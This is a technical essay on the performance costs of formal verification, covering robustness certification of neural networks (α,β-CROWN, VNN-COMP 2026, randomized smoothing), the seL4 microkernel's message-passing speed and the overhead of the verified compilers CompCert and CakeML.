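The certified students were checked first with the methods that need the least compute. Misclassified images were set aside, the rest were attacked, and those that survived the attack were tested with interval bounds and then tighter linear bounds. Only images still undecided went to the branch-and-bound stage of α,β-CROWN, the leading complete verifier, with a limit of 400 seconds. The times below are for part of one A100 GPU, and each test set has 10,000 images.

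| Dataset and ε (ℓ∞) | Training, hours | Certifying the test set, hours | Average seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.1 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 | 72.5 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 24.9 | 42.8 | 15 |

On CIFAR-10, certification took seven times as long at the smaller radius, 2/255, as at the larger one, because training at 2/255 gives the interval bounds much less weight, which makes the network more accurate but harder to verify. A long tail of slow images also raises the averages. At 2/255, there were 331 images that the attack failed to break but the verifier did not certify. If each of them ran to the 400-second limit, they account for about half of the total time.

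A time limit can make a lack of computing look like a lack of robustness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, include results for six certifiably trained networks on which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, which adds up to nearly 35 days of computing without an answer. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a seven-layer network had 66.04% certified accuracy and 6.58% timeouts, while a wider version had 60.28% and 14.33%. The narrow network looks clearly better. Yet if all the undecided images were robust, the wide one would lead by 74.61% to 72.62%. (The narrow network slightly beats AD-CERT's certified accuracy at this radius, and its clean accuracy is four points higher.)

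### The 2026 competition

The VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on standard networks, using cloud hardware of equal cost. A tool gains ten points for each correct proof or counterexample, scores nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won in July 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third.

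The time limits suggest what the field considers feasible. The 3,373 checks in the main track had a combined limit of 132 hours, an average of about 141 seconds each. ACAS Xu, a long-standing benchmark, has 45 networks of 300 neurons each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, single checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds per check, but we can't tell from the limit how many checks finish in time.

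Tests of larger networks involve concessions. VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters, has only 18 checks, averaging 20 minutes each, and some let the attacker change just one pixel. The two vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters, two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their designers shrank them to make verification possible and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to bound. They also removed images that a simple method could certify or an attack could break, so success rates on this benchmark would be a poor guide to results on typical images.

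The verifiers are unverified programs and are therefore part of the trusted computing base. Two safeguards against their errors are the heavy penalty for wrong answers and a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. Rounding is harder to guard against. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but deployed networks compute with rounded ones, so Ladner and colleagues accept that different software may give different results for a case very close to the boundary.

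### Paying during training

A Lipschitz network needs only one run per image to give both the label and the certified radius. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report that ordinary smoothing with 2,000 runs per image reaches 56.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of about 0.14, compared with 41.2% for LipNeXt, a Lipschitz network. They tested only 2,048 images. LipNeXt has two billion parameters and the smoothed network is much smaller, so smoothing takes well under 2,000 times as much computation.

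Earlier Lipschitz networks were slow to train because each training step rebuilt every orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers, using matrix inversions, exponentials or Fourier transforms. Hu and colleagues instead make small updates that each take at most five extra matrix multiplications, and they correct accumulated errors once per epoch (one pass through the training data). Their one-billion-parameter network, LipNeXt, takes 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an earlier design with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt is faster partly because it tolerates low-precision arithmetic, which runs much faster on modern GPUs. These figures don't measure overhead in the sense used here, which would require timing an unconstrained network of the same size.

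For methods based on interval bounds, Melis and colleagues give the compute needed to process one batch of training images in terms of T, the compute needed for ordinary training, and M, the number of steps in the attack.

| Training method | Cost per batch | With M = 1 | With M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | T | T | T |
| Adversarial | (M + 1)T | 2T | 9T |
| Interval bounds only | 2T | 2T | 2T |
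| AD-CERT | (M + 2)T, plus one run of the teacher | 3T + run | 10T + run |

AD-CERT used one attack step on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and eight at 2/255, so its overhead was at least 200% and 900% respectively. Most of the 900% comes from the attacks. A developer who would have used adversarial training anyway already needs nine times the compute of standard training, and making the network certifiable adds little more than 11% per batch. The teacher needs its own adversarial training first, but it can be reused for many students.

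Slow verification also makes training harder to tune. To find the best settings, developers would have to certify a network for each candidate, which is rarely practical at three days per network. Melis and colleagues therefore did little tuning and relied on indicators that take less compute, such as the share of images that interval bounds alone could certify. Better settings may exist that have not been found.

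### Attempts to make smoothing cheaper

Certification can be made faster with almost no loss of accuracy. Voracek's 2024 method uses confidence bounds that stay valid however often the program checks them, so it can stop sampling early. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, it took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, eight times as fast as standard smoothing, and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, five times as fast. Its certified accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of standard smoothing's at every radius. Another method trains a second network to predict the vote counts. It needs only 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, but preparing its training data took at least 180 hours, and it has no formal guarantee.

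Lin and colleagues propose a method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, that could save more computation. It takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet, and it needs no special training with noisy images. The method runs the network once and measures how the network's internal features respond to small changes in each pixel. It assumes this response is linear and estimates how noise would spread the class scores. It then approximates the resulting class probabilities with a standard distribution that takes very little computation to sample, and draws 100,000 samples from it.

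The confidence bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of these samples, but not the difference between the approximation and the real network. Lin and colleagues prove that this difference shrinks as the spread of the scores gets smaller, but their proof contains an unspecified constant, and the algorithm never subtracts the difference from the radius. They still describe the certificates as formally valid.

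The paper's results give a strong reason to doubt this. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, standard smoothing at σ = 0.5 certifies 8.4% of images at radius zero, which means only that the network predicts the correct class on more than half of the noisy copies of each image. The new method reports 85.4%. So for at least 77% of the images, it reports a majority that standard smoothing failed to confirm with 100,000 noisy samples. On ImageNet the figures are 0.4% and 67.0%. The linear approximation evidently breaks down at this noise level, and the smoothing theorem gives no guarantee when p isn't a true lower bound. The theorem also doesn't apply to the network without noise. Until someone bounds the approximation error, I would treat the method as a faster way to estimate robustness and leave it out of any comparison of certified methods.

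ProxC, a method by Zargarbashi and colleagues, gives an explicitly weaker guarantee. It starts with a few hundred typical images and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. For a new image, it adds noise once, runs the classifier, and approves the label if the classifier's confidence exceeds a preset threshold. The threshold is the lowest that keeps wrong approvals acceptably rare among the images that failed the full certificate, after a correction for what an attacker could do within the radius.

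ProxC replaces 1,950 certification runs with one. The label still comes from a vote among 50 noisy copies, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51, or 39 times fewer. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, ProxC approved 56.1% of images, against 70.1% for the full certificate. The gap widens with the radius. At 0.5 the figures were 29.0% and 54.7%, and at 0.75 ProxC had no reported results while the full certificate still covered 45.5%. Running the full certificate whenever ProxC rejects an image recovers the lost approvals but takes 829 runs on average, 2.4 times fewer than running it on every image.

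ProxC guarantees that, on average, it will approve a label changed by an attacker for at most 5% of future inputs. The measured rate was 2.3%. Since ProxC approves only 56.1% of images, the 5% limit means that up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong. The error rate may also be much higher for particular classes than the average. The guarantee assumes that attackers perturb typical images and can't choose which ones arrive. This is reasonable for auditing a large dataset, but not for a security checkpoint. Smoothing's failure probability of 0.1%, by contrast, applies to each image separately.

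Using more compute can also be worthwhile. Any single noise level is a compromise between accuracy and radius. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) chooses the level for each image, which adds 60% to the compute needed per image. An attacker could exploit this if a small perturbation changed the chosen level, so the method also smooths the choice to keep it constant around the image. On CIFAR-10, it improved on earlier image-specific methods by a relative 15.6% to 20.0% at radii from 0.5 to 1.

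### Text classifiers

Certificates for text can define a small change by counting edits, since words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, after training it to sort news articles into four topics. The full smoothing certificate, which classifies many randomly edited copies of each article, covered 89.3% of articles against the insertion of one token (a word or part of a word), 61.8% against three insertions and 14.6% against five. ProxC, which uses a single run to approve each article, covered 70.7%, 23.9% and 4.5% for the same numbers of insertions. An attacker who can write whole sentences can insert far more than five tokens.

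Complete verifiers have so far needed much smaller networks. The VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP covers two tasks: screening medical queries and recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier examines only the small classifier (about 4,000 parameters) that reads these numbers, and gets 20 seconds per check. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants with typos, changed words or new phrasing, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. A proof covers every point in that box, but it doesn't cover the language model, and a rewording the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box.

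In both cases, the certificate covers a choice among two or four labels. A chatbot's reply is a long series of choices among many thousands of tokens, and neither result shows how much compute it would take to certify such a reply.

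## The seL4 microkernel

The main loss to look for in verified conventional software is speed. The operating-system kernel seL4 is a good test case because its developers wanted both a complete proof and the speed of the fastest unverified kernels.

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with unlimited access to the hardware. In Linux it includes file systems, network code and device drivers, and a bug in any of them can crash or expose the whole machine. A microkernel runs only essential functions in privileged mode, such as switching between programs and controlling their access to memory. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, each in its own address space (the memory it can access). According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), the seL4 microkernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating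 system.

A microkernel's small size makes a proof feasible, but separating the parts makes the system slower. When a program on Linux saves a file, the file system calls the disk driver as a function inside the kernel. On a microkernel, the program sends a message to the file system, which sends another to the driver, and the kernel delivers both. This message passing is called inter-process communication (IPC).

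In *SkyBridge*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2019) timed the steps of a one-way seL4 message on an Intel Skylake processor. The message took 493 clock cycles of about 0.3 nanoseconds each. Entering and leaving privileged mode took 209 cycles, and switching the address space took 186. The kernel's own logic, including the check of the sender's capability, took the remaining 98. A capability is a token held by the kernel that records a right to use something. The first two steps took four-fifths of the time, and both are hardware operations that an unverified microkernel with separate address spaces would also need.

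### What the proof covers

The central theorem in *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) is that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The proof, done in Isabelle, has two steps, which can be illustrated with the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides what runs next. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, or none. A more detailed specification narrows this to taking turns in order of priority, and describes the queues needed to do so. One step shows that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one allows, and the other shows that the C code does only what the detailed one allows. Klein and colleagues also proved that the kernel cannot crash or loop forever, whatever the programs running on it do.

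Later proofs show that the kernel can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability. Another tool checks the machine code produced by the ordinary compiler GCC against the C code. This technique, called translation validation, lets the developers keep GCC's optimisations without having to trust GCC. Heiser's 2022 slides, *Security Is No Excuse for Poor Performance!*, list this check for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, but only the proof about the C code for Intel-type processors.

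The proofs still assume that the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. They don't rule out leaks of information through timing, and they don't yet cover the multicore or real-time versions.

### Where the proof could cost speed

As with the Java sorter, the proof adds no instructions to the compiled program, and it can justify removing some. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to it. Klein and colleagues proved a chain of invariants, facts that hold before and after every kernel operation, about the tree in which seL4 records how capabilities derive from one another. These imply that if the capability for a block has no children in the tree, nothing in the system can still be using that memory, so one pointer comparison replaces a search. An unverified kernel could use the same shortcut, but its developers would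 have to rely on informal reasoning that it was safe.

Some design choices made for the proof might slow the kernel down. The programmers could not call functions through pointers, use "goto", or pass the addresses of local variables, which is a common way to return large results. The kernel also keeps interrupts off most of the time and checks for waiting ones only at a few points. More checks would let the kernel respond to interrupts sooner but lengthen the proof. Klein and colleagues say that almost all operations are short enough not to need a check. The exception is destroying objects, which the kernel can pause and resume.

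Other choices did little harm to performance or improved it. Earlier kernels in the same family, L4, already ran mostly without interruption because this improved average speed. The team wrote a tool that generates code for packing several values into one machine word, together with its proof, and the generated code was smaller and faster than GCC's own version. They also wrote the kernel's C code by hand, although translating their prototype automatically would have simplified the proof, because automatic translation would have removed most opportunities for manual tuning. By contrast, a UCLA project in the 1970s reported that the simplifications needed for verification made its kernel about ten times slower.

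### Message speed

According to seL4's *Performance* page, the original aim was for the kernel to be no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. In 2009, Klein and colleagues measured 224 cycles for a one-way message on an Arm processor. On the same board, OKL4, an unverified L4 kernel, took 206 cycles with hand-written assembly code and 756 with ordinary C code. seL4 was therefore 8.7% slower than the assembly version of OKL4, just within the target. However, the proof did not yet cover the optimised C code used to reach 224 cycles.

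Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported a proof of this fast path in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. *Microkernel Performance Metrics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists 188 cycles on the same type of processor in 2013, 9% fewer than OKL4 had needed. This comparison is the closest thing to a measurement of the proof's overhead, since both kernels belong to one family and ran on similar hardware. It suggests that the overhead for messages is close to zero, though nobody has built a version of seL4 without the proof's restrictions to test this directly.

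The benchmark page of November 2026 gives these averages for the standard version. A call goes from a client program to a server program in another address space, and the reply goes back to the client. The last two columns show the totals for call and reply combined.

| Processor | Call, cycles | Reply, cycles | Sum, cycles | Sum, microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A9, 1.0 GHz | 372 | 354 | 726 | 0.73 |
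| Arm A57, 1.9 GHz | 419 | 431 | 850 | 0.45 |
| Intel Haswell, 3.4 GHz | 790 | 653 | 1,443 | 0.42 |
| Intel Skylake, 3.4 GHz | 741 | 597 | 1,338 | 0.39 |
| RISC-V U54, 1.5 GHz | 744 | 751 | 1,495 | 1.00 |

The page also states that seL4 outperforms all other microkernels "by a factor of 2 to 10 times on key benchmarks". Several outside groups have tested this. Mi and colleagues compared seL4 with Fiasco.OC, another L4 kernel, and with Google's Zircon. Heiser's 2022 slides list a second comparison of the same kernels, by Gu and colleagues (2020). *Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) used a Raspberry Pi 4, a small Arm computer. The newest figures, from October 2026, are in *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seL4 on the older Raspberry Pi 3B+.

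| Round trip in cycles | Processor | seL4 | Fiasco.OC | Zircon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues | Intel Skylake | 986 | 2,717 | 8,157 |
| Gu and colleagues | Intel Xeon | 1,450 | 3,057 | 8,151 |
| Chen and colleagues | Arm A72 | 1,376 | 2,883 | |
| Xu and colleagues | Arm A53 | 517 | | |

In these tests seL4 was 2.1 to 8.3 times as fast as its rivals. The four studies are not fully independent, since Haibo Chen of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is an author of each. But each presents a way of communicating that is faster than ordinary seL4 messages, so its authors had little reason to overstate seL4's speed.

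seL4's lead over Fiasco.OC, now called L4Re, may have shrunk. L4Re's *Performance Overview* gives 702 cycles for a message between address spaces on the Raspberry Pi 4, in the faster configuration. If that figure covers one direction, a round trip takes about 1,404 cycles, nearly the same as the 1,376 that Chen and colleagues measured for seL4. On the Arm A53, L4Re's 691 cycles are still more than two and a half times seL4's 249 for a call and 268 for a reply, though the boards were different.

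seL4's own Skylake figures now add up to 1,338 cycles, but Mi and colleagues measured 986 on nearly the same processor. In 2022 the project quoted 760 for an unspecified Intel-type processor. In the current tests, the client uses the floating-point unit and the server doesn't, which may add work to each switch. Compiler and kernel versions have also changed. Whatever the reason, a difference of a third between two tests of the same kernel is much larger than the original 10% target, so small differences between kernels measured by different people mean little.

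Xu and colleagues show how much of the time spent passing messages goes to hardware isolation. Their kernel, safeL4, puts the system's services in one address space and relies on Rust to keep them apart, so a message becomes little more than a function call. A call took 32 cycles and a reply 12. This design adds the Rust compiler and its core libraries to the trusted computing base, and safeL4 has no correctness proof. seL4 was still faster at allocating memory, taking 538 cycles against safeL4's 949, because it uses one lock for the whole kernel, a simpler design that also suits a proof, whereas safeL4 locks each object separately.

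### Costs the message tests miss

These benchmarks repeat one message in a tight loop, so everything the kernel needs stays in the processor's fast caches. In real use, each switch between programs pushes out cached data that they will need again. Mi and colleagues measured this effect with a small database on seL4, split into a client, an encryption server and a storage server. For 16-byte entries, an operation took 2,707 cycles when all three shared one address space and used function calls. Adding a pause to each call, as long as an seL4 message, raised this to 4,735 cycles. Real messages raised it to 7,929, so the indirect effects of switching added more time than the messages themselves. With 1,024-byte entries, each operation involved more real work, and using messages made it take 40% longer, compared with nearly three times as long for 16-byte entries.

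All of these losses come from dividing a system into isolated programs, and an unverified microkernel would have them too. But the isolation also keeps the kernel small enough to verify. Someone choosing between seL4 and Linux needs to know how fast a whole system runs on each.

### A whole operating system on seL4

LionsOS is an operating system for embedded devices such as drones and payment terminals, built on seL4 by a team that includes the kernel's creators. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) tests it mainly on network traffic, which forces many switches between programs. The network driver passes each incoming packet to a component that works out which program the packet is for. Another component then copies the packet into that program's memory. The driver and both components each run in their own address space.

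A separate machine sent packets at a rising rate to the system under test, which sent them straight back. The first board had an Arm A53 processor, slowed to 1 GHz to prevent overheating, and a 1 Gb/s network connection. With everything on one core, LionsOS returned the full 1 Gb/s and left about a third of the core idle. Linux levelled off near 500 Mb/s because it had used up the core. Linux also took three to ten times as long to return packets.

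On an Intel Xeon with a 10 Gb/s connection, LionsOS again handled the full load on one core, with about 20% to spare. Linux reached its limit at 4 Gb/s and then slowed as more packets arrived. Linux didn't catch up on either machine when the work was spread over several cores, although running two copies of the test program on the Xeon nearly doubled its throughput. Using several cores made LionsOS less efficient because messages between cores take longer. Its processor load rose from 64% to 78% of one core on the Arm board and nearly doubled on the Xeon.

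Other microkernel systems were slower. Genode, which is also modular, reached about 100 Mb/s on the Arm board. A commercial system, which the team could not name under the terms of its licence, reached at most 390 Mb/s on a similar board. Heiser and colleagues attribute their own system's speed to simple components, each written for one purpose.

The file tests were less favourable to LionsOS. It read and wrote raw data on a memory card at speeds similar to Linux's, and used much less processor time for small blocks. When the test opened, read and closed a series of 512-byte files, Linux was slow to open the first one but then cached the directory. LionsOS had no such cache and fell behind after five files. It also took far longer to close files, because it cleans up immediately while Linux postpones the work.

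The network results don't measure how much verification slows a system. Heiser and colleagues left verification of the LionsOS components out of scope, although they cite a proof of a fast network driver, made with automated tools. The kernel's proof doesn't cover the multicore runs. It probably doesn't cover the single-core runs either, because LionsOS limits each program's processor time with a feature of seL4's real-time version, whose proof Heiser expects in 2027. The results do show that a verified kernel need not slow the software running on it, as long as finishing the proofs doesn't require slower code.

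Contributors to *Performance comparison with non-L4 kernels*, a discussion on seL4's forum, also question whether the comparison with Linux is fair. One says the tests mostly compare two implementations of the internet protocols. LionsOS uses lwIP, a small library that serves one program on one core, whereas the Linux implementation has to serve many programs on many cores. The tests also used only large packets. The same contributor expects small packets to favour seL4 even more, and recalls running identical software on both systems and seeing seL4 handle roughly four times the load, though that figure was an estimate rather than a measurement.

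Xu and colleagues independently compared seL4 with Linux by running the database SQLite on a Raspberry Pi. seL4 was again faster, but SQLite, the file system and the drivers all shared one address space, so the test avoided the messages between them that might have slowed seL4 down.

### The dispute over IPC

Chen and colleagues built HongMeng, a microkernel that Huawei uses in phones, cars and routers, and they argue that IPC still limits microkernels in general-purpose devices. With every service isolated, their phones sent an average of 41,000 messages per second, about 70 times as many as their routers. In their talk slides, they say that this made phones two to three times slower.

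The average rate cannot explain such a slowdown by itself. At 1,376 cycles per round trip, 41,000 messages a second take 56 million cycles, less than 3% of one 2 GHz core. Even if cache effects tripled that, it would stay below 9%. The slowdown must come from bursts of messages, or from moments when the user is waiting. In the paper's example, an app first touches part of a file mapped into its memory, and the memory manager has to ask the file system for the data. In HongMeng this took 7,092 cycles with the two services separated, against 3,432 in Linux. Merging the services cut it to 5,290, and letting them share one record of which file data was in memory cut it to 3,785. Almost half of the saving came from sharing that record, so faster messages alone would not have closed the gap.

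HongMeng therefore merges these services on phones and moves some others into the kernel's address space, where they are less isolated. Apps start 17% faster than on Linux. But a fault in one merged service can corrupt the other, and the core kernel has grown to 90,000 lines, which makes a full proof like seL4's much harder.

Heiser and colleagues reply that their network tests are at least as demanding. A 1 Gb/s connection carries 81,000 full-size packets per second in each direction, which means hundreds of thousands of switches between programs. To test how much message speed mattered, they added delays to every seL4 system call on the Xeon, based on the round-trip times from Mi and colleagues. They added 865 cycles to imitate Fiasco.OC and 3,585 to imitate Zircon. The system still handled 10 Gb/s with both delays, though only barely with the longer one. Subtracting 493 cycles per call,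 to imitate instantaneous messages, made little difference.

A delay loop does not disturb the caches as a slower kernel might, and subtracting the direct overhead leaves the indirect overhead in place. The database test by Mi and colleagues suggests that this could matter a lot. But Heiser and colleagues also inserted an extra component that only passed packets on. This added real switches with all their side effects, and processor load barely increased.

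The likely reason is batching. Under heavy load, a LionsOS component handled up to two dozen packets each time it ran, so the time taken by a switch was spread across them. An app waiting for one piece of a file can't spread that time. Chen and colleagues observe that most messages on their devices are requests of this kind, where the program can't continue without the answer. Both sets of measurements can therefore be right. Heiser and colleagues limit their claim to embedded systems and allow that the problem may be real for smartphones. The speed of a single message on a verified kernel is a poor guide to the final system's performance unless one also knows how often programs have to wait for a reply.

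### Other verified kernels

The proof of CertiKOS, a research kernel from Yale University, covers several cores running the kernel at once, which seL4's proof does not. Atmosphere is a newer microkernel written in Rust. According to Xu and colleagues, its proofs show that the code meets its specification, uses memory safely and never leaks it. Atmosphere's users have to trust the Rust compiler and the automatic prover, whereas seL4's users don't have to trust the compiler on processors covered by its machine code check.

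Neither kernel appears in the speed tests by Mi, Chen or Xu and their colleagues, and comparing cycle counts alone could mislead. Heiser says that seL4 is the only verified kernel that controls access through capabilities, which take time to check. Xu and colleagues found that seL4 needed 379 cycles to access one of its own objects on the Raspberry Pi 3B+, and that 124 of those went to looking up the capability, decoding it and checking the caller's rights. A kernel with simpler permissions could skip some of that work and look faster, even if verification had slowed it more elsewhere.

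## Verified compilers: CompCert and CakeML

A proof about seL4's C code doesn't rule out mistakes in how the compiler translates that code, and compilers do make them. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* quotes researchers who tested C compilers on randomly generated programs in 2011. They found bugs in the optimising stages of every compiler they tested except CompCert, which they tested for about six years of processor time. CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct in Rocq, and AbsInt sells it for safety-critical software. CakeML is a verified compiler for a dialect of ML, a family of functional programming languages.

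### What the theorem guarantees

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, used AI agents to port CompCert from Rocq to Lean, and they give its correctness theorem in one line. In words, for every C program p and assembly program a:

If compile(p) = OK(a), then every observable behaviour of a matches a behaviour that the C semantics allows for p.

The observable behaviour is whether the program stops, runs forever or fails, together with its input and output operations in order. It doesn't include running time, so a compiler that produced very slow code could still satisfy the theorem. A compiler that rejected every program could also satisfy it, because the theorem applies only when compilation succeeds. If the C program does something the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the assembly program may do anything from then on.

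CompCert translates C to assembly in about twenty passes through a series of intermediate languages. Each language has a formal definition of what its programs do, and each pass has a proof that its output behaves like its input. Together, the proofs cover the whole sequence of passes. Chamois CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* (2026), an annotated source listing for an improved version of CompCert, shows each pass next to its proof file. The proofs can be much longer than the code. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) reports about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof for the pass that replaces function calls with the function's body.

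The theorem starts after parsing and ends at assembly code. The preprocessor, assembler and linker therefore stay in the trusted computing base, along with some unproved code that expands special instructions, such as those that copy blocks of memory.

### Moving a calculation out of a loop

Suppose a program contains this loop, where all the values are integers:

```
while (k < n) {
    x = a / b;
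    s = s + x * t[k];
    k = k + 1;
}
```

Nothing in the loop changes a or b, so the slow division gives the same result every time. Dividing once, before the loop, avoids the repetition but can introduce a crash. If k is already at least n, the original program never divides, so it doesn't matter if b is zero. The changed program divides anyway, and crashes if b is zero. An attempt to prove the change correct would fail on this case.

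Monniaux and Six avoid the problem by combining two simpler steps. The compiler first copies one iteration of the loop in front of it, and then removes the division from the loop that remains:

```
if (k < n) {
    x = a / b;
    s = s + x * t[k];
    k = k + 1;
    while (k < n) {
        s = s + x * t[k];
        k = k + 1;
    }
}
```

For the copying step, the compiler records which old instruction each new instruction came from. A checker confirms that the two instructions are identical, and that the instructions that can follow the new one are copies of those that can follow the old one. The proof shows that if both programs run side by side, they have the same values in registers and memory after every step, and the new program is at a copy of the old program's position.

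The second step depends on the invariant that x = a / b whenever the program reaches the top of the inner loop. This holds on the first arrival because the copied iteration has just set x to a / b and then changed only s and k. Each pass through the loop body does the same, so by induction the invariant holds on every iteration. The division therefore only stores a value that x already has, and the compiler can delete it. If the body also contained b = b + 1, the invariant would fail and the division would stay. For a calculation that reads memory, the compiler must also show that no write in the loop could alter the value it reads.

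Copying iterations made object files about 5% larger on average on 64-bit Arm. Leroy and Jean-Baptiste Tristan had proved a more direct method correct in 2009, but it never went into CompCert, mainly because it was too slow on large functions.

### Speed against GCC

CompCert's vendor, AbsInt, claims that on "typical embedded processors", which it doesn't name, CompCert's code runs twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code and 20% slower than GCC's code at optimisation level 3. AbsInt's chart of 23 benchmarks stops at level 2, so it doesn't support the 20% figure.

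Independent measurements mostly use level 2 (-O2). Monniaux and Six tested their improved compiler on four processors, using the Polybench suite of small numerical programs and a few larger applications. Wang and colleagues compared the official CompCert 3.17 with a recent GCC on an AMD desktop processor. They used 29 programs from CompCert's test suite and the six programs in SPEC CPU2026 written entirely in C that CompCert accepts.

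| Compiler | Processor | Benchmarks | GCC version | Average extra time or cycles | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved CompCert, 2021 | Arm Cortex-A53 | Polybench and applications | 8.3 | 10% | 23% fewer to 87% more |
| Improved CompCert, 2021 | RISC-V Rocket | Polybench and applications | 9.3 | 29% | 0% to 184% more |
| Improved CompCert, 2021 | Intel Xeon Gold 6138 | Polybench and applications | 8.3 | 21% | 3% fewer to 189% more |
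| Improved CompCert, 2021 | Kalray KV3 | Polybench and applications | 7.5 | 8% | 13% fewer to 88% more |
| CompCert 3.17 | AMD Ryzen 9 5900X | 29 small programs | 15.2 | 26% | |
| CompCert 3.17 | AMD Ryzen 9 5900X | 6 SPEC programs | 15.2 | 50% | 1% to 119% more |

The first four rows also appear in *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides about the improved version, now called Chamois CompCert. The figures date from 2021.

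On the Cortex-A53, the new optimisations cut the cycle count by 16% on average. Without them, the same compiler would have needed about 31% more cycles than GCC at -O2 and, judging by the results for individual programs, about 23% more than GCC at -O1. With them, it came within about 3% of GCC at -O1. Even the version without them included an experimental instruction scheduler that the official release lacks.

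The C standard lets a compiler combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which skips a rounding step and can slightly change the result. CompCert may not do this, because its proof requires the exact value that its definition of C prescribes. Monniaux and Six therefore switched the feature off in GCC for these tests to keep the comparison fair. This isolates the effect of CompCert's missing optimisations, but a user who leaves the feature on may see a larger gap between the two compilers.

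On the SPEC programs, the slowdown ranged from 1% for the database SQLite to 119% for a simulation of particle transport. The other three simulations took 52% to 59% longer than with GCC, and a compression program took 39% longer. Wang and colleagues ran each SPEC test only once, on different days for different compilers, so the 1% slowdown could be noise, but the 119% slowdown is very unlikely to be.

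AbsInt's 20% figure therefore looks optimistic for the official compiler. It is close to the result for the small programs, but GCC is usually at least as fast at level 3 as at level 2, and the losses on SPEC are already much larger. The figure may still be right for the older embedded processors that many of AbsInt's customers use.

### Where the time goes

Most of the gap comes from GCC optimisations that CompCert lacks. Monniaux and Six found several by studying the short Polybench loops. To read an element of a two-dimensional array, CompCert's code may multiply the row number by the row length on every pass, where GCC's code adds a constant to the previous address. CompCert's code also repeatedly converts 32-bit loop counters to 64 bits, which GCC can do once before the loop. GCC's code can also start fetching data for the next iteration before the current one has finished.

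Instruction order also affects speed. Official CompCert keeps roughly the order of the source code. A simple processor like the Cortex-A53 runs instructions in the order given and waits whenever a value isn't ready, so a compiler can save time by placing other useful instructions where the processor would wait. The Xeon reorders instructions itself and depends less on the compiler. CompCert has a different disadvantage there, because it always uses two instructions to load a number from memory and add it to another, which x86 processors can do in one.

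Modern x86 processors also have vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. CompCert has no pass that turns ordinary loops into vector code, while GCC has done this in simple cases at -O2 since version 12. This difference could explain part of the larger gap in the 2026 results, but measuring how much would require a run with GCC's vectoriser switched off.

Apart from the rule about rounding, none of this is a limit on what people can prove. *Formally Verifying Optimizations with Block Simulations* describes how the Chamois developers added two optimisations that GCC performs even at -O1, including the one that replaces multiplications in loops with additions. AI agents can now do some of this work. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6-astra 24 hours to make the Lean port's output faster without weakening the theorem. It wrote and proved passes that unroll loops,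 reorder instructions and keep execution paths separate so that the compiler can simplify each one.

Programs from the small test suite then ran in 11.7% less time than with the original CompCert. The gap with GCC, estimated from the earlier figures, shrinks from about 26% to 11% on this suite and from about 50% to 36% on SPEC. Both estimates probably overstate the improvement somewhat, since the agent used these programs to choose and tune its changes. The Lean version also takes about twice as long as the original to compile a program.

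### Unproved optimisers with proved checkers

In the loop example, an unproved program picks the loops to unroll and finds the invariants. A bug in that program can produce slow code or a proposal that the checker rejects, but the checker is proved correct, so it won't accept wrong code. This is a form of translation validation, the technique seL4's developers use to check GCC's output. CompCert's register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers, has worked this way since version 2.0 in 2013, according to the CompCert project's news page.

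Bonneau and colleagues give an example for instruction scheduling. The original code computes

r1 = a × b, then r3 = a − b, then r2 = r1 + c,

and the scheduler proposes

r3 = a − b, then r4 = a × b, then r2 = r4 + c.

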